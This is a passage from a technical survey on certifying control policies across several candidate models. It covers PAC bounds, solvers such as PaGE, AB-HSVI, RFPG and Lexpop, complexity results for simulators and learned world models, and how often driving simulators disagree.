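2. Compute the policy's worst-case performance within these intervals. If the intervals are correct, this is a lower bound on its true performance in that environment.
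3. Take the smallest of these lower bounds as the certified performance.

The chance of error in step 1 covers all the transitions together. The drone model has 86,912 transitions, so if all of them were unknown, each interval could have only about a one-in-a-billion chance of being wrong. Schnitzer and colleagues reduce the number of runs needed by pooling the data for transitions known to have the same probability.

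The final guarantee is *probably approximately correct* (PAC). With confidence $1-\eta$, the policy performs worse than the certified level in at most a share $\varepsilon$ of all environments, weighted by how likely each is to occur. For $N$ verification environments, $\varepsilon$ solves

$$\sum_{i=0}^{N-K} \binom{N}{i} \varepsilon^i (1-\varepsilon)^{N-i} \;=\; \sum_{i=K}^{N} \binom{N}{i} (1-\gamma)^i \gamma^{N-i} \;-\; (1-\eta).$$

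The sum on the right is the probability that at least $K$ of the $N$ lower bounds are correct. Subtracting the required confidence from it gives the probability of error that can still be allowed for an unrepresentative sample of environments. The left side is the probability of drawing at most $N-K$ bad environments when their true share is $\varepsilon$.

The equation holds for any $K$, so one can try every value and keep the smallest $\varepsilon$. The experiments use $N = 300$ and $\eta = 0.01$. All 300 lower bounds are correct with a probability of only 97%, below the required 99%, but at least 299 are correct with a probability of 99.96%. Schnitzer and colleagues report a risk bound of 0.027, which is slightly higher than necessary, since $K = 299$ gives about 0.022. If the 300 environments were known exactly, the bound would be 0.015, by the same calculation as for failure-free runs.

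The drone's certified performance is 0.71. This means, with 99% confidence, that on at most 2.7% of days the drone has less than a 71% chance of reaching its target safely. On those days it might always fail, and on the rest it can still fail up to 29% of the time. Averaged over all days, its chance of success is at least 0.973 × 0.71, or about 69%. The policy fell below the certified level in only 0.3% of 1,000 fresh environments.

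An engineer can certify a higher performance level by ignoring the worst few verification environments, but the risk bound then rises:

| Environments ignored | Risk bound | Observed, drone | Observed, aircraft collision avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| 5 | 5.2% | 2.3% | 1.7% |
| 10 | 7.5% | 5.7% | 4.6% |

The risk bound depends on the number of environments but not on the number of states or parameters. With 300 verification environments, it is 2.7% both for the drone, which has 15 parameters, and for a betting game with one. In a benchmark with 150 verification environments, it is 5.5%. Reducing the bound to 1 in 10,000 with 99% confidence would take at least 46,050 environments, even if the engineer knew each one exactly.

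The interval method also assumes that the modeller knows which transitions are possible and that the same ones are possible in every environment. It therefore does not cover the clean probe, whose readings are possible in some models and impossible in others. Schnitzer and colleagues explain that one can instead estimate the policy's performance directly from complete runs, if the estimate comes with a lower bound of known confidence. If nothing is known about the model, this approach usually limits the specification to a fixed number of steps.

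The guarantee also requires the verification environments and the agent's operating environment to be independent draws from the same distribution. The engineer does not need to know this distribution but has to be able to sample from it. If all 300 test days were in summer, the 2.7% bound does not apply to winter flights. It also does not apply if someone deliberately picks a day on which the policy fails.

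## What existing solvers have handled

Worst-case bounds for a finite list of models do not show how long a particular task will take. In 2023, van der Vegt and colleagues built PaGE ("partial game exploration"), the first program specifically for almost-sure reachability with several candidate models, and tested it on lists of up to 256 models. PaGE is a prototype that runs on top of Storm.

### Solving a game piece by piece

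PaGE treats the task as a game in which each position consists of the current state and the knowledge set. The agent picks an action, and an opponent then picks a model from the knowledge set, which determines where the action can lead. The agent wins from a position if it can reach a goal with probability 1 whatever the opponent does.

The full game can have exponentially many positions, so PaGE explores a limited number of them and solves that piece twice. The first time, it treats every unexplored position as a loss for the agent, so any explored position where the agent still wins is also a win in the full game. The second time, it treats unexplored positions as wins, so any position where the agent still loses is a loss in the full game. PaGE keeps these results and builds a new piece, without exploring beyond the positions it has settled. It stops when it has settled the starting position.

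A policy that works in five models also works in any subset of them, so a win for a set of five is also a win for all 31 of its non-empty subsets in the same state. If no policy works in both model 3 and model 7, the agent also loses with every larger knowledge set that contains both. With 40 models, there are about 275 billion such sets. PaGE therefore only needs to store the largest winning sets and the smallest losing ones.

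The opponent may pick a different model at every step, although the true model never changes. A policy that wins the game therefore works in every candidate model, but PaGE can miss policies that work. In the hall with two lifts, for example, the opponent can always pick the model in which the lift just called is broken, so PaGE would report that no policy exists, although alternating between the lifts succeeds with probability 1. Van der Vegt and colleagues prove that this error cannot occur if no run ever returns to a state it has left.

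### Why 24 models can be harder than 99

Van der Vegt and colleagues gave each solver 30 minutes and 32 GB of memory per task. For comparison, they turned each list of models into a POMDP and ran two existing POMDP solvers on it. One explores the beliefs that the agent could reach. The other uses a satisfiability (SAT) solver to look for larger and larger policies, so it can find a policy but can never show that none exists. A successful policy exists for every task in this table:

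| Task | Models | States | PaGE, smallest knowledge sets first | PaGE, largest first | Belief solver | SAT solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross a road with one car | 99 | 4,000 | 5.9 s | 6.1 s | time-out | time-out |
| Avoid a hidden hole | 199 | 474 | 6.4 s | out of memory | out of memory | time-out |
| Catch a moving target | 256 | 14,641 | 82.5 s | 65.3 s | 16.2 s | time-out |
| Signals, then guesses | 20 | 43 | 131 s | 198 s | 218 s | time-out |
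| Signals, then guesses | 24 | 51 | time-out | out of memory | out of memory | time-out |

The number of models predicts difficulty poorly. PaGE solved the road task, with 99 possible starting positions for the car, in about six seconds. It failed on the guessing task with 24 models and only 51 states, as did breadth-first and depth-first exploration.

The guessing task is the earlier example that needs exponentially many memory nodes. Each signal rules out one model of a pair, and a wrong guess can then rule out the other. Once the guessing starts, each of the 12 pairs can therefore have only its first model left, only its second, or neither, which gives up to $3^{12}$ (about 531,000) knowledge sets. Each of these can also occur at different stages of the guessing. For the road task, PaGE never had to build a game with more than 8,001 positions.

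Van der Vegt and colleagues find that the number of positions to explore predicts running time well, with exceptions. For example, PaGE solved the largest target-catching game, which had 1.8 million positions, faster than a guessing game with 192,000.

The order of exploration can also decide whether PaGE succeeds. With 199 possible positions of the hole, PaGE ran out of memory using its default order, which explores large knowledge sets first, but finished in 6.4 seconds when it explored small ones first.

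PaGE was better at showing that the guessing task is impossible with one guess too few. Starting with small knowledge sets, it took about 8 seconds for 24 models and 348 seconds for 32. No run in this task returns to an earlier state, so PaGE's negative answer proves that the task is impossible.

### Bounds on the best possible reward

PaGE handles only guarantees with probability 1. For numerical targets, one can simplify the search by considering only policies that ignore the history. In *Decomposition Methods for Solving Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Models*, Steimle, Ahluwalia and colleagues do this for problems where the agent acts for a fixed number of steps. They look for a deterministic policy that depends only on the current state and the time, and that maximises either a weighted average of the expected rewards in the models or the expected reward in the worst model.

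One branch-and-bound method first solves each model separately. No shared policy can do better in any model than that model's own best policy, so these solutions give an upper bound on the value of a shared policy. The method then picks a state and time and creates a branch for each action available there. Within a branch, the policies for all models must take the same action at that point but can differ elsewhere. Solving the models again under this constraint gives a new bound, which is usually tighter. If the bound is no higher than the value of the best shared policy found so far, the method abandons the branch.

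For the three pumps without a probe, each model's own best policy succeeds with probability 1, so the initial bound is 1. Requiring the policy to start pump 1 in all three models lowers the success probability in model 1 to 0, and the other two branches fail in the same way. The method would correctly return 0 as the worst-case value of the best deterministic policy, but it would miss the random choice that achieves ⅔.

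Steimle and colleagues tested the weighted average on 480 small machine-maintenance tasks, each with 5 to 20 models, four or eight states, and four or eight steps. With a limit of 300 seconds per task, their method found a policy within 1% of the best in 409 tasks, while two methods based on integer programming solved only 50. The worst-case running time grows in proportion to the number of models but exponentially with the number of states times the number of steps. With four actions, four states and four steps, there are about 4.3 billion policies, and with eight states there are about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$.

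Running time also depended on how much the models' probabilities differed. For tasks with eight states, four steps and 20 models, the average was under 0.1 seconds when the probabilities were nearly equal. When they differed most, the average was 255 seconds. Many of those runs reached the time limit, and the remaining gap between the best policy found and the upper bound averaged 8%.

A policy that uses its history can do better, and the agent may need one if it does not see the full state. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2025) computes such policies for several candidate POMDPs, using the link between the worst case and the least favourable prior. Each deterministic policy has an expected reward in each model. Given a set of these policies, a linear program finds the prior over models that minimises the highest expected reward any of them achieves. Its dual gives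 the probabilities with which the agent should choose among the policies. If the number of steps is fixed, an algorithm can generate every policy that might be useful, and the answer is exact.

That quickly becomes impractical, so for discounted rewards without a deadline Bovy and colleagues use an approximate method called AB-HSVI. For each prior, it keeps a lower and an upper bound on the best reward. It finds the prior that is least favourable to the policies found so far, searches for better policies under that prior, and repeats until the two bounds nearly meet. Even if the run stops early, the agent can guarantee the lower bound in every model by mixing the policies found, and no policy can guarantee more than the upper bound.

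In RockSample, one of their two benchmarks, a robot on a grid has to find out which rocks are worth collecting. Each model makes different rocks valuable. With 99 states and two models, AB-HSVI took 1,281 seconds. With three models, it reached the one-hour limit with a lower bound of 13.30 and an upper bound 2.25 higher. On a 3×3 grid, Bovy and colleagues compared the time for a joint policy with the total time for solving the models one by one:

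| Models | Time for a joint policy, relative to separate solutions |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.1 times |
| 3 | 17.7 times |
| 4 | 65.1 times |

Running time also depends on the layout. With two models and 33 states, the method took 131 seconds when the rocks were near the robot's starting position and 1,589 seconds when they were far away. The other benchmark, about protecting an endangered bird species, was harder despite its small size. After an hour on an instance with four states, three actions and three models, the lower bound was 56.0 and the upper bound 84.5.

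### Splitting a family into groups

Engineers often describe a large family of models with a short program that leaves some constants open, such as the coordinates of an obstacle. Most models in such a family behave identically in most states, so a solver can store the shared transitions once instead of going through the models one by one.

In *Policies Grow on Trees*, Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues (2024) divide a family of models into groups and find one memoryless policy for each. In their example, a delivery robot scans for a chair when it enters a room, then uses the policy for that chair position. The method suits agents that can identify the model, or at least its group, before they act.

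The algorithm starts with the whole family and takes three steps:

1. Solve a game in which an opponent picks the model afresh for every action. If the agent can reach the required probability of success, its policy works in the whole group.
2. Otherwise, suppose that the agent could pick the most favourable model for every action. If it would still fall short, no member of the group has an adequate policy.
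3. If neither test settles the matter, split the group in two and repeat.

The opponent in the step 1 game has the same freedom as in a rectangular uncertainty set, so a failure there is inconclusive. Splitting limits which models the opponent can choose and eventually settles every member, because a group of one is an ordinary MDP. In one benchmark, Andriushchenko and colleagues covered 94 million MDPs with 246 policies in under 30 minutes, while solving the MDPs one at a time covered only 3.7% of them in 24 hours.

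For the three pumps, the game over the whole list fails because the opponent can make any pump crash. If the algorithm splits the list into {1} and {2, 3}, it can use "start pump 2" for model 1 and "start pump 1" for the other two. It may return the same two policies when the clean probe is available, even though a single policy that reads the probe works in all three models. So a result with several groups does not rule out a single policy for the whole list. If both group policies read the probe first, they agree in every state they share, and a final step merges them into that single policy.

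If no model in a group has an adequate policy, no single policy can work for the whole family, because it would also have to work in that group.

### Training on the worst model

An agent that cannot identify its group needs one policy for the whole family. Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2025) search for such a policy in *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs*. Their method, RFPG, adjusts the probabilities with which a finite-state controller picks actions and updates its memory. The controller has a fixed number of memory nodes.

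RFPG begins each round by finding the model in the family where the current controller does worst. It then takes ten gradient steps to improve the controller in that model, after which a different model may be the worst. Improving the controller in one model can make it worse in another, so RFPG keeps the best controller from all rounds.

RFPG finds the worst member for a controller without checking each member separately. It combines the controller and the family into one MDP in which the only choice left is which member's version of a transition to use. PAYNT, a tool for analysing families of Markov models, then searches this MDP for the member with the lowest reward. The controller's worst-case value is therefore computed over the whole family rather than estimated from simulations. But RFPG gives no upper bound on what a better controller could achieve.

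In a small example, an agent must cross a grid with an obstacle in one of three positions. The agent cannot see its own position and detects only whether its row contains an obstacle. Controllers optimised for one obstacle position hit the obstacle at least once on average when it is in some other position. RFPG found a controller with two memory nodes whose chance of hitting the obstacle is at most about 2% in any of the three positions.

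The main tests used families of 81 to about 131,000 POMDPs and a time limit of one hour. Solvers designed for a single POMDP could not handle the full families, so Galesloot and colleagues ran them on ten sampled members and evaluated the resulting controllers on the whole family. For the largest family, the best of these controllers achieved 64% of the worst-case value that RFPG achieved when trained on every member, while RFPG trained on only the ten sampled members achieved 91%. In a family of 1,600 members, however, training RFPG on ten of them gave a better worst-case value than training it on all of them.

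In a family of 140 models, training on randomly chosen members worked almost as well as training on the worst one. In the largest family, random choice gave much worse and more erratic results.

The gradient steps require much more computation when each model has many states. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) replaces them with Lexpop, a method that trains a recurrent neural network on simulated runs and then extracts a finite-state controller that imitates it. PAYNT finds the candidate model in which the controller performs worst, Lexpop adds that model to the training set, and the cycle repeats.

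The network's own score is only an estimate from 512 simulated runs in members of the training set. The extracted controller's score, like RFPG's, covers the whole family. The next table gives worst-case scores averaged over ten one-hour runs, excluding the most extreme results. Higher is better, and scores are comparable only within a row. The Lexpop scores are for an extraction method that lets the engineer cap the number of memory nodes.

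| Task | Models | States | RFPG | Lexpop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rover | 6,000 | 86 | 299.2 | 294.7 |
| Obstacles | 12,000 | 380 | −205.1 | −218.3 |
| Avoid, large version | 7,056 | 45,000 | −228.4 | −170.5 |
| Drone | 3,200 | 44,000 | 0.01 | 0.59 |
| Moving obstacles | 400 | 262,000 | −2,113.8 | −86.9 |

RFPG did better than Lexpop on the two tasks with few states, but worse on the rest. On the last two tasks, Hudák and colleagues had to limit RFPG to one memory node because it could not finish even one round with more.

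Extraction can lose some of what the network has learned. In the large version of Avoid, the gap between the network's estimated score and the controller's verified score widened during training. Hudák and colleagues attribute this to the controller's limited memory, because a similar network without that limit matched the original network.

### Choosing a tool

The sizes below are from published tests, and harder tasks of the same size may be out of reach.

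| Requirement | Tool | Sizes in tests | What a result establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal with probability 1 in every model | PaGE | 256 models with 14,641 states, but not 24 models with 51 states | The policy works in every model |
| High average or worst-case reward without using the history | Branch-and-bound | 20 models with 4 to 8 states | How far the policy is from the best of its kind |
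| High worst-case discounted reward with hidden state | AB-HSVI | 2 to 5 models with up to 99 states | Lower and upper bounds for all policies |
| A required success probability, with the group known in advance | Policy trees | 94 million models | Each policy works throughout its group |
| One controller for a large family | RFPG for few states, Lexpop for many | 131,000 models (RFPG) or 262,000 states (Lexpop) | The controller's worst-case value, with no upper bound for others |

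Failures look different from tool to tool. PaGE runs out of time or memory without an answer. Branch-and-bound and AB-HSVI can reach the time limit with a wide gap between their bounds. RFPG and Lexpop always run until the time limit and return a controller, so the only sign of failure may be a score that is too low or keeps fluctuating.

None of these failures proves that no safe policy exists. PaGE ran out of memory on the hidden-hole task with one exploration order but found a policy in seconds with another. A low score from RFPG or Lexpop may mean that the controller needed more memory nodes or more training.

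Some results rule out every policy, such as an AB-HSVI upper bound below the required reward or a negative answer from PaGE for models without cycles. The test that takes the least computation is to solve each fully visible model separately before starting a joint search. If any one of them has no adequate policy, no policy can work for the whole list.

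## Which of these costs carry over to simulators and learned world models

Engineers usually have a candidate model as a simulator or a world model rather than a table of transition probabilities. A simulator is a program that takes a state and an action and uses random numbers to produce the next state, and a world model is a simulator that a neural network has learned from data. The lower bounds for tables also hold for simulators, because a simulator can implement any small table. The algorithms still work in principle, but a short program can have far more states than anyone could list. Guarantees with probability 1 need some outcomes to be impossible, and learned models rarely give any outcome probability zero.

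### Hard tasks in short programs

The hard lists of models that encode quantified Boolean formulas can be written as very short simulators. The simulator for one clause needs only a counter for the current variable, a source of random bits and a test of whether each new value makes the clause true. The almost-sure search is therefore PSPACE-hard in every simulator language that has counters, conditions and random bits.

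This concerns what the language can express, not the simulators engineers actually write in it. For example, twenty warehouse simulators that differ only in floor friction may well have equal supports and so count as one.

### What a bit of state costs

A simulator that stores its state in $n$ bits can have $2^n$ states. For safety in $m$ listed simulators, the time bound that Chatterjee and colleagues prove for written-out models becomes

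$$|A| \cdot 2^{2n+m}.$$

Adding a simulator doubles this bound, and adding a bit of state quadruples it. A simulated robot arm that stores ten joint positions and ten velocities as 32-bit numbers has 640 bits of state, so the exponent is 1,281 with one simulator and 1,300 with twenty. With a parity condition, the exponent is $4n+m$, so the number of simulators matters even less relative to the size of the state.

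Even for one simulator, every algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case. *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability* (Rintanen, 2004) describes states by Boolean variables and actions by short rules for changing them. If the agent sees all the variables, deciding whether some plan reaches a goal with probability 1 is EXPTIME-complete, a result Rintanen credits to Littman. Together with the time bound for parity conditions, this result makes the problem EXPTIME-complete for $m$ listed simulators too. Unlike the result for written-out lists, this one rules out a polynomial-time algorithm without any unproven assumption.

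Accepting an approximate answer does not make the problem easier in general. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 2011) proves that finding a policy within any fixed amount of the best total reward is EXPTIME-hard for a compactly described MDP, although it is easy for an MDP written out in full. The proof uses rewards too large to write out, so it does not directly cover success probabilities.

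A repetition argument fills this gap for safety without a deadline. Rintanen's hardness proof also works for plans without loops, which must reach the goal within a bounded number of steps. Suppose such a task restarts every time the agent reaches the goal, and a missed deadline counts as a crash. If the agent can always meet the deadline, it stays safe forever with probability 1. Otherwise, every round has at least a fixed positive chance of failure, so the agent eventually crashes with probability 1. Even an algorithm that could only distinguish a best safety probability of 1 from 0 would therefore solve an EXPTIME-complete problem.

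The problem requires more computation still when $k$ bits select a simulator instead of the simulators being listed explicitly. Ten on/off settings give 1,024 simulators and about $10^{308}$ possible knowledge sets. The recursive search may have $2^k$ unfinished calls at once, so it needs exponential memory. The formula construction shows that no algorithm can avoid exponential memory in the worst case. If the state holds the number of a variable and the $k$ bits hold the number of a clause, a short program can describe a formula with exponentially many variables and clauses. Deciding whether such formulas are true is EXPSPACE-complete.

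These costs arise only when runs are long and there are many states. If the deadline is polynomially many steps away, the problem is PSPACE-complete for one simulator, and it remains so for $m$ simulators or a family indexed by $k$ bits, because an algorithm can check which simulators allow each history, one history at a time, and reuse the same memory. The number of steps has to be small relative to the length of the input, though. *On the Complexity of Value Iteration* (2018) points out that a deadline written in binary is a compact description of a very large model, since twenty binary digits are enough to write a million steps.

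The search is also easier without randomness. Rintanen recalls that planning in one deterministic simulator with a known starting state is PSPACE-complete. The same holds for $m$ listed deterministic simulators, because the algorithm only has to store the current state and a step counter between the few splits of the list.

### When every outcome is possible

A neural network that predicts one of several outcomes usually ends in a softmax layer. The layer turns the network's scores $z_1, z_2, \ldots$ into probabilities:

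$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_l e^{z_l}}.$$

A softmax gives every outcome a positive probability in every state, because an exponential is never zero. All networks with the same set of outcomes therefore have the same supports, so no observation shrinks the knowledge set, and the almost-sure algorithm can keep one network and discard the rest. As with additive smoothing, no policy is safe with probability 1 if the outcomes include even one bad state.

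For reachability, the verdict can be wrong in either direction, because it depends on whether the model contains a trap and not on the policy. Suppose a robot stands still in a learned model of a building, and the network gives it a one-in-a-billion chance per step of appearing at its charger. If nothing can end the run first, the robot reaches the charger with probability 1, as it would under any other policy. If the model has a trap, such as a fall down the stairs that ends the run, the network gives even a motionless robot some chance of falling, so no policy reaches the charger with probability 1.

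Exact zeros occur in practice, but often for reasons unrelated to the environment. In 32-bit arithmetic, an outcome whose score is about 104 below the highest gets a probability that rounds to zero. Some generators sample only from the $k$ most probable outcomes, which gives every other outcome probability zero. A certificate that relied on such zeros could become invalid if an engineer changed $k$ from 50 to 51, even if the network stayed the same.

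Threshold guarantees are still possible, but they generally need a deadline, because a small risk at every step adds up. If each step has at least a one-in-a-million chance of entering a bad state, the agent stays safe for a million steps with probability at most 37%.

*PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) proves a related result for systems with continuous states, known dynamics and random disturbances. The proof assumes the disturbances have a known bounded range and can fall near any point in it. Some starting state then has a positive chance of staying safe forever if and only if the safe region contains a set that no disturbance can push the system out of. World models for continuous states often predict a normal distribution, which has no bounds, so no bounded region contains such a set.

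If the range of possible disturbances is known, Wu and colleagues can compute a set of this kind without knowing how likely each disturbance is. They then use samples to certify that the system reaches the set within a deadline without first leaving the safe region. The guarantee holds for unlimited time, but the bounds on the disturbances have to come from outside the data.

An engineer can also get some use from the almost-sure algorithm by deleting improbable transitions from every network, removing at most a share $\eta$ of the probability for each state and action, and then searching for a policy that is safe with probability 1 in all the pruned networks. In each original network, this policy stays safe for $T$ steps with probability at least $1 - T\eta$, because it can fail only if a deleted transition occurs. If $\eta$ is one in a million and $T$ is 10,000, this lower bound is 99%.

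If a learned model of the pump probe gives false readings one time in a million, pruning removes them and makes the simple policy that uses the probe workable again. Pruning can't do this for a probe that errs 10% of the time, so the agent has to take repeated readings. A search on the pruned models can therefore fail even when some policy meets the threshold.

Giving every outcome a positive probability does not make the search easy either. In a task built from a false formula with $n$ variables set by chance and $m$ clauses, every policy fails in some model with probability at least $1/(m2^n)$. Softmax networks can keep their stray probabilities far below this without extreme scores, so deciding whether a policy meets a success threshold just below 1 by a deadline is still PSPACE-hard. But with 20 such variables and 40 clauses, the threshold must be within about 1 in 42 million of 1. This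 argument does not show that the problem is hard at a threshold of 0.99.

### Simulators with different internal states

An MEMDP requires all its models to have the same states and the agent to see those states. Two physics engines may store different state variables, and two neural networks almost certainly will, even if both produce the same kind of camera image. The agent then sees only the observations they share.

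One can treat such simulators as a single POMDP whose hidden state records which simulator is running and its internal state. Brice and colleagues define their problem this way, as one POMDP in which an opponent picks the starting state from several options. Bovy and colleagues had shown that this form covers candidate models with different transitions, observations and rewards. If each of the $m$ simulators has $n$ bits of state, the combined simulator needs only about $n + \log_2 m$ bits.

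Hiding the state increases the worst-case computing time far more than adding simulators does. Rintanen proves that deciding whether an agent can reach a goal with probability 1 is 2-EXPTIME-complete when the agent sees only some of the variables, so the worst-case time is 2 raised to an exponential. An algorithm may have to track the set of possible states, and with 20 hidden bits the number of such sets has about 316,000 digits. The problem permits several starting states, so it already covers lists and indexed families of simulators. In the table, the results for one simulator are from Rintanen's paper, and the others follow from the arguments above.

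| What the agent sees | One simulator | $m$ listed simulators | Family indexed by $k$ bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full state | EXPTIME | EXPTIME | EXPSPACE |
| Part of the state | 2-EXPTIME | 2-EXPTIME | 2-EXPTIME |
| Nothing | EXPSPACE | EXPSPACE | EXPSPACE |

Each entry is the class for which reaching a goal with probability 1 is complete, without a deadline.

Hidden state makes planning hard even when the model is small enough to write out and an approximate answer is acceptable. Lusena and colleagues prove that, unless P equals PSPACE, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a fixed fraction of the best expected reward over a finite number of steps in every POMDP.

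The engineer can sometimes avoid the hidden state. If the positions and velocities of all objects determine what every simulator does next, they can serve as a common visible state. They are not enough if one simulator also reuses the contact forces from its previous step.

Some recurrent world models also avoid the doubly exponential search time. If each network updates its internal state deterministically from the agent's actions and observations, the agent can run all $m$ networks as it acts and track their internal states. Together, these states can serve as the visible state of an MEMDP. This combined state has $nm$ bits, so the search takes time exponential in $nm$. The method fails for networks that draw part of their internal state at random, because the agent cannot see the draw.

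### When one can only run the simulator

A simulator's source code may show that an outcome is impossible, but runs alone cannot. A tester who has only runs therefore cannot find a certificate of almost-sure reachability, and Akshay and colleagues prove that such a tester cannot check one supplied by someone else either.

A known lower limit on the non-zero probabilities makes both possible in a small model, but a simulator can have too many states for the test to be practical. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) requires a minimum number of samples of every action in every state, including each state the learner discovers. A simulator with 30 bits of state may have about a billion states. At 299 samples per action and state, the tester would need about 320 billion samples for each action.

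Akshay and colleagues also work out when a certificate for a learned model remains valid in the real environment. They rank each state by the expected number of steps to the goal in the learned model, so the rank falls by exactly 1 per step on average in that model. If no rank exceeds 100 and the learned model assigns less than 1% of the probability to the wrong next states at every state, the error changes the average next rank by less than 1. The rank therefore still falls on average in the real environment.

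This also guards against the spurious transitions that softmax introduces. If the robot waits for a spurious transition with a probability of one in a billion, its rank is about a billion, and the same argument would require the learned probabilities to be accurate to one in a billion. In experiments by Akshay and colleagues, certificates often remained valid even when the errors were too large for their theorem to apply. With several candidate environments, the tester needs a separate ranking for each.

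### Certificates for world models

A world model can predict well on average and still lead an agent into danger. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Yu (2026) argues that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety, because errors can also enter through observations, memory, planning, execution or later updates. Two other papers from 2026 offer formal certificates of predictive accuracy, but neither certifies that a policy meets a specification.

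*Certified World Models* (Wang, 2026) uses a symmetry property called equivariance. A world model is equivariant if transforming a scene, for instance by rotating it, transforms the prediction in the same way. Wang assumes that the network is exactly equivariant, that the real dynamics have the same symmetry, and that the transformations preserve distances in the network's internal representation. Under these assumptions, the prediction error is the same in every transformed scene, for any number of steps. Only the basic transformations need to be checked. In one experiment, checking six reflections covered all 64 of their combinations.

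Under the theorem, the model's error is the same in every scene, but it can still be large. If the model's estimate of a distance is off by a metre in one scene, it is off by a metre in all 64. Wang proves that when the symmetry is only approximate, differences between scenes can grow in proportion to $e^{\lambda T}$ over $T$ steps, where $\lambda$ is the rate at which nearby trajectories separate. At that rate, with $\lambda = 0.5$, a difference of 0.001 grows to 0.1 in about nine steps. Making the initial difference a thousand times smaller delays this by only about 14 steps.

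An agent can use such a horizon to decide when to observe again. Wang tested this on a simulated chaotic system with 40 variables and a fixed number of observations. With a schedule based on an equivariant model, the forecast error exceeded the limit 10% of the time in the median run. An unconstrained model overestimated $\lambda$, so its schedule used up the observations too early, and the error exceeded the limit 63% of the time. For public world models without built-in symmetry, Wang's method gives only a candidate horizon, which the engineer has to check on held-out data.

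The certificate covers many scenes but only one world model, and it does not provide one policy that is safe in every candidate model. In the three-pump example, renumbering the pumps turns any candidate model into any other, so an equivariant world model could predict all three cases perfectly, given which pump is faulty. But without a probe, no policy is safe in all three. Wang's theorem transforms the agent's actions along with the scene, and an agent cannot do that without knowing which pump is faulty.

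*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimates individual transition probabilities from an agent's behaviour. The agent chooses between two goals, one requiring exactly $r$ successes in $n$ attempts at the same transition and the other exactly $r+1$. Its first action shows which goal it has chosen. An agent that plans well picks the more probable goal, so the value of $r$ at which its choice switches gives an estimate of the transition probability. For a probability of 0.3 and 100 attempts, the switch comes at $r = 30$, which gives an estimate of 30.5/101, or about 0.302.

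Suppose the agent's success probability on these goals falls short of the best possible by at most a fraction $\delta$, which must be below ½. Lu and colleagues prove that the estimate $\hat{P}$ then differs from the true probability $P$ by at most

$$\frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)} + \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,P(1-P).$$

For 100 attempts, $\delta = 0.01$ and $P = 0.3$, this is about 0.007. They also prove that where an agent performs badly, its behaviour can fit a wrong model of the environment, so behaviour alone is not enough to identify the true one.

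In a maze with 625 states, the agent found near-optimal routes when a key and a door were at certified transitions. It often got stuck in loops when a pen and paper were at transitions that had failed certification.

The theorem assumes a finite, fully visible environment and a deterministic policy. It also assumes the agent can reach any state from any other with probability 1, which excludes a crash that ends the run. The certification step needs the true transition probability, or a reliable estimate of it, as a reference. Lu and colleagues suggest taking this reference from a simulator, logged data or targeted tests, but an engineer with references for every transition could check a policy against them directly.

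Errors also add up over a run. In an environment with 20 states, even if every transition had a certificate with $n = 100$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the model could assign about 5.5% of the probability to the wrong next states at each step. The resulting bound on the error in a success probability reaches 100% after about 18 steps.

The theorem covers one environment at a time, and its test does not suit an agent that has to learn which environment it is in. The agent answers the questions before gathering any evidence, so its answers produce the same estimate in every candidate environment. With $n = 100$ and $\delta = 0.01$, one estimate cannot be close enough to two true probabilities if they differ by more than about 1.6 percentage points. For the noisy pump probe, the true probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, so no agent can pass the test for that transition in all three models, even though the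 task has a limit-sure guarantee.

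## Judging a certificate obtained on several simulators

Even if every check was correct, a finding that a policy is safe in several simulators carries over to the real environment only if that environment behaves like at least one of them. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways a simulator can mislead. It can create false confidence by being more benign than reality, or false alarms by reporting failures that do not happen in reality. False alarms waste engineers' time, but false confidence can make a safety certificate worthless.

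### How often driving simulators disagree

In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) ran 592 driving scenarios in pairs of simulators, one fast and simple, the other slow and detailed. The two simulators' results matched in 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for another. In nearly all of the matching scenarios the car drove safely, and it failed in both simulators in only 1.7% of scenarios. Such agreement is weak evidence, because two simulators that each reported failures in 10% of scenarios, independently, would agree 82% of the time.

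Anyone relying on a certificate needs to know how often a pass is wrong. The researchers reran a sample of scenarios that the car had passed in the simple simulator, this time using the detailed one. The car failed in 20% of them on an emergency-braking task and in 16% on a highway task. These scenarios came from a search for dangerous situations, so the rates would probably be lower in ordinary driving. On a third task, in which another vehicle cuts in front of the car, a search that used only the simple simulator ran 3,675 tests and found no failures that also occurred in the detailed simulator. A search in the detailed simulator found 772 failures in 1,920 tests.

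Detailed simulators can also give different results from each other. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) tested a pedestrian-detection system in two commercial simulators. The only consistent finding about when the system failed was that it was likely to violate its safety requirement at speeds above 72 km/h.

Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, tested three lane-keeping systems in three simulators to see whether failures found in some simulators recur in others. When they searched for failures in one simulator, 47% of those they found recurred in both of the others. When they searched in two simulators at once, 70% recurred in the third. Part of this improvement may come from requiring failures to recur in only one more simulator instead of two. The best pair of simulators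 also depended on the driving system. Failures found with one pair recurred 99% of the time for one system but only 25% of the time for another, so evidence that a set of simulators works well for one policy may not apply to another.

Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023) found in *Two is Better Than One* that two general-purpose simulators together predicted the failures of a small electric car better than either did alone. However, they compared the predictions with a digital twin, a software replica of the car, not with the car itself. Their method reports a failure only when both simulators agree. That reduces false alarms, but for a safety certificate a failure in either simulator should count until somebody has explained it.

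### Comparing simulation with a real car

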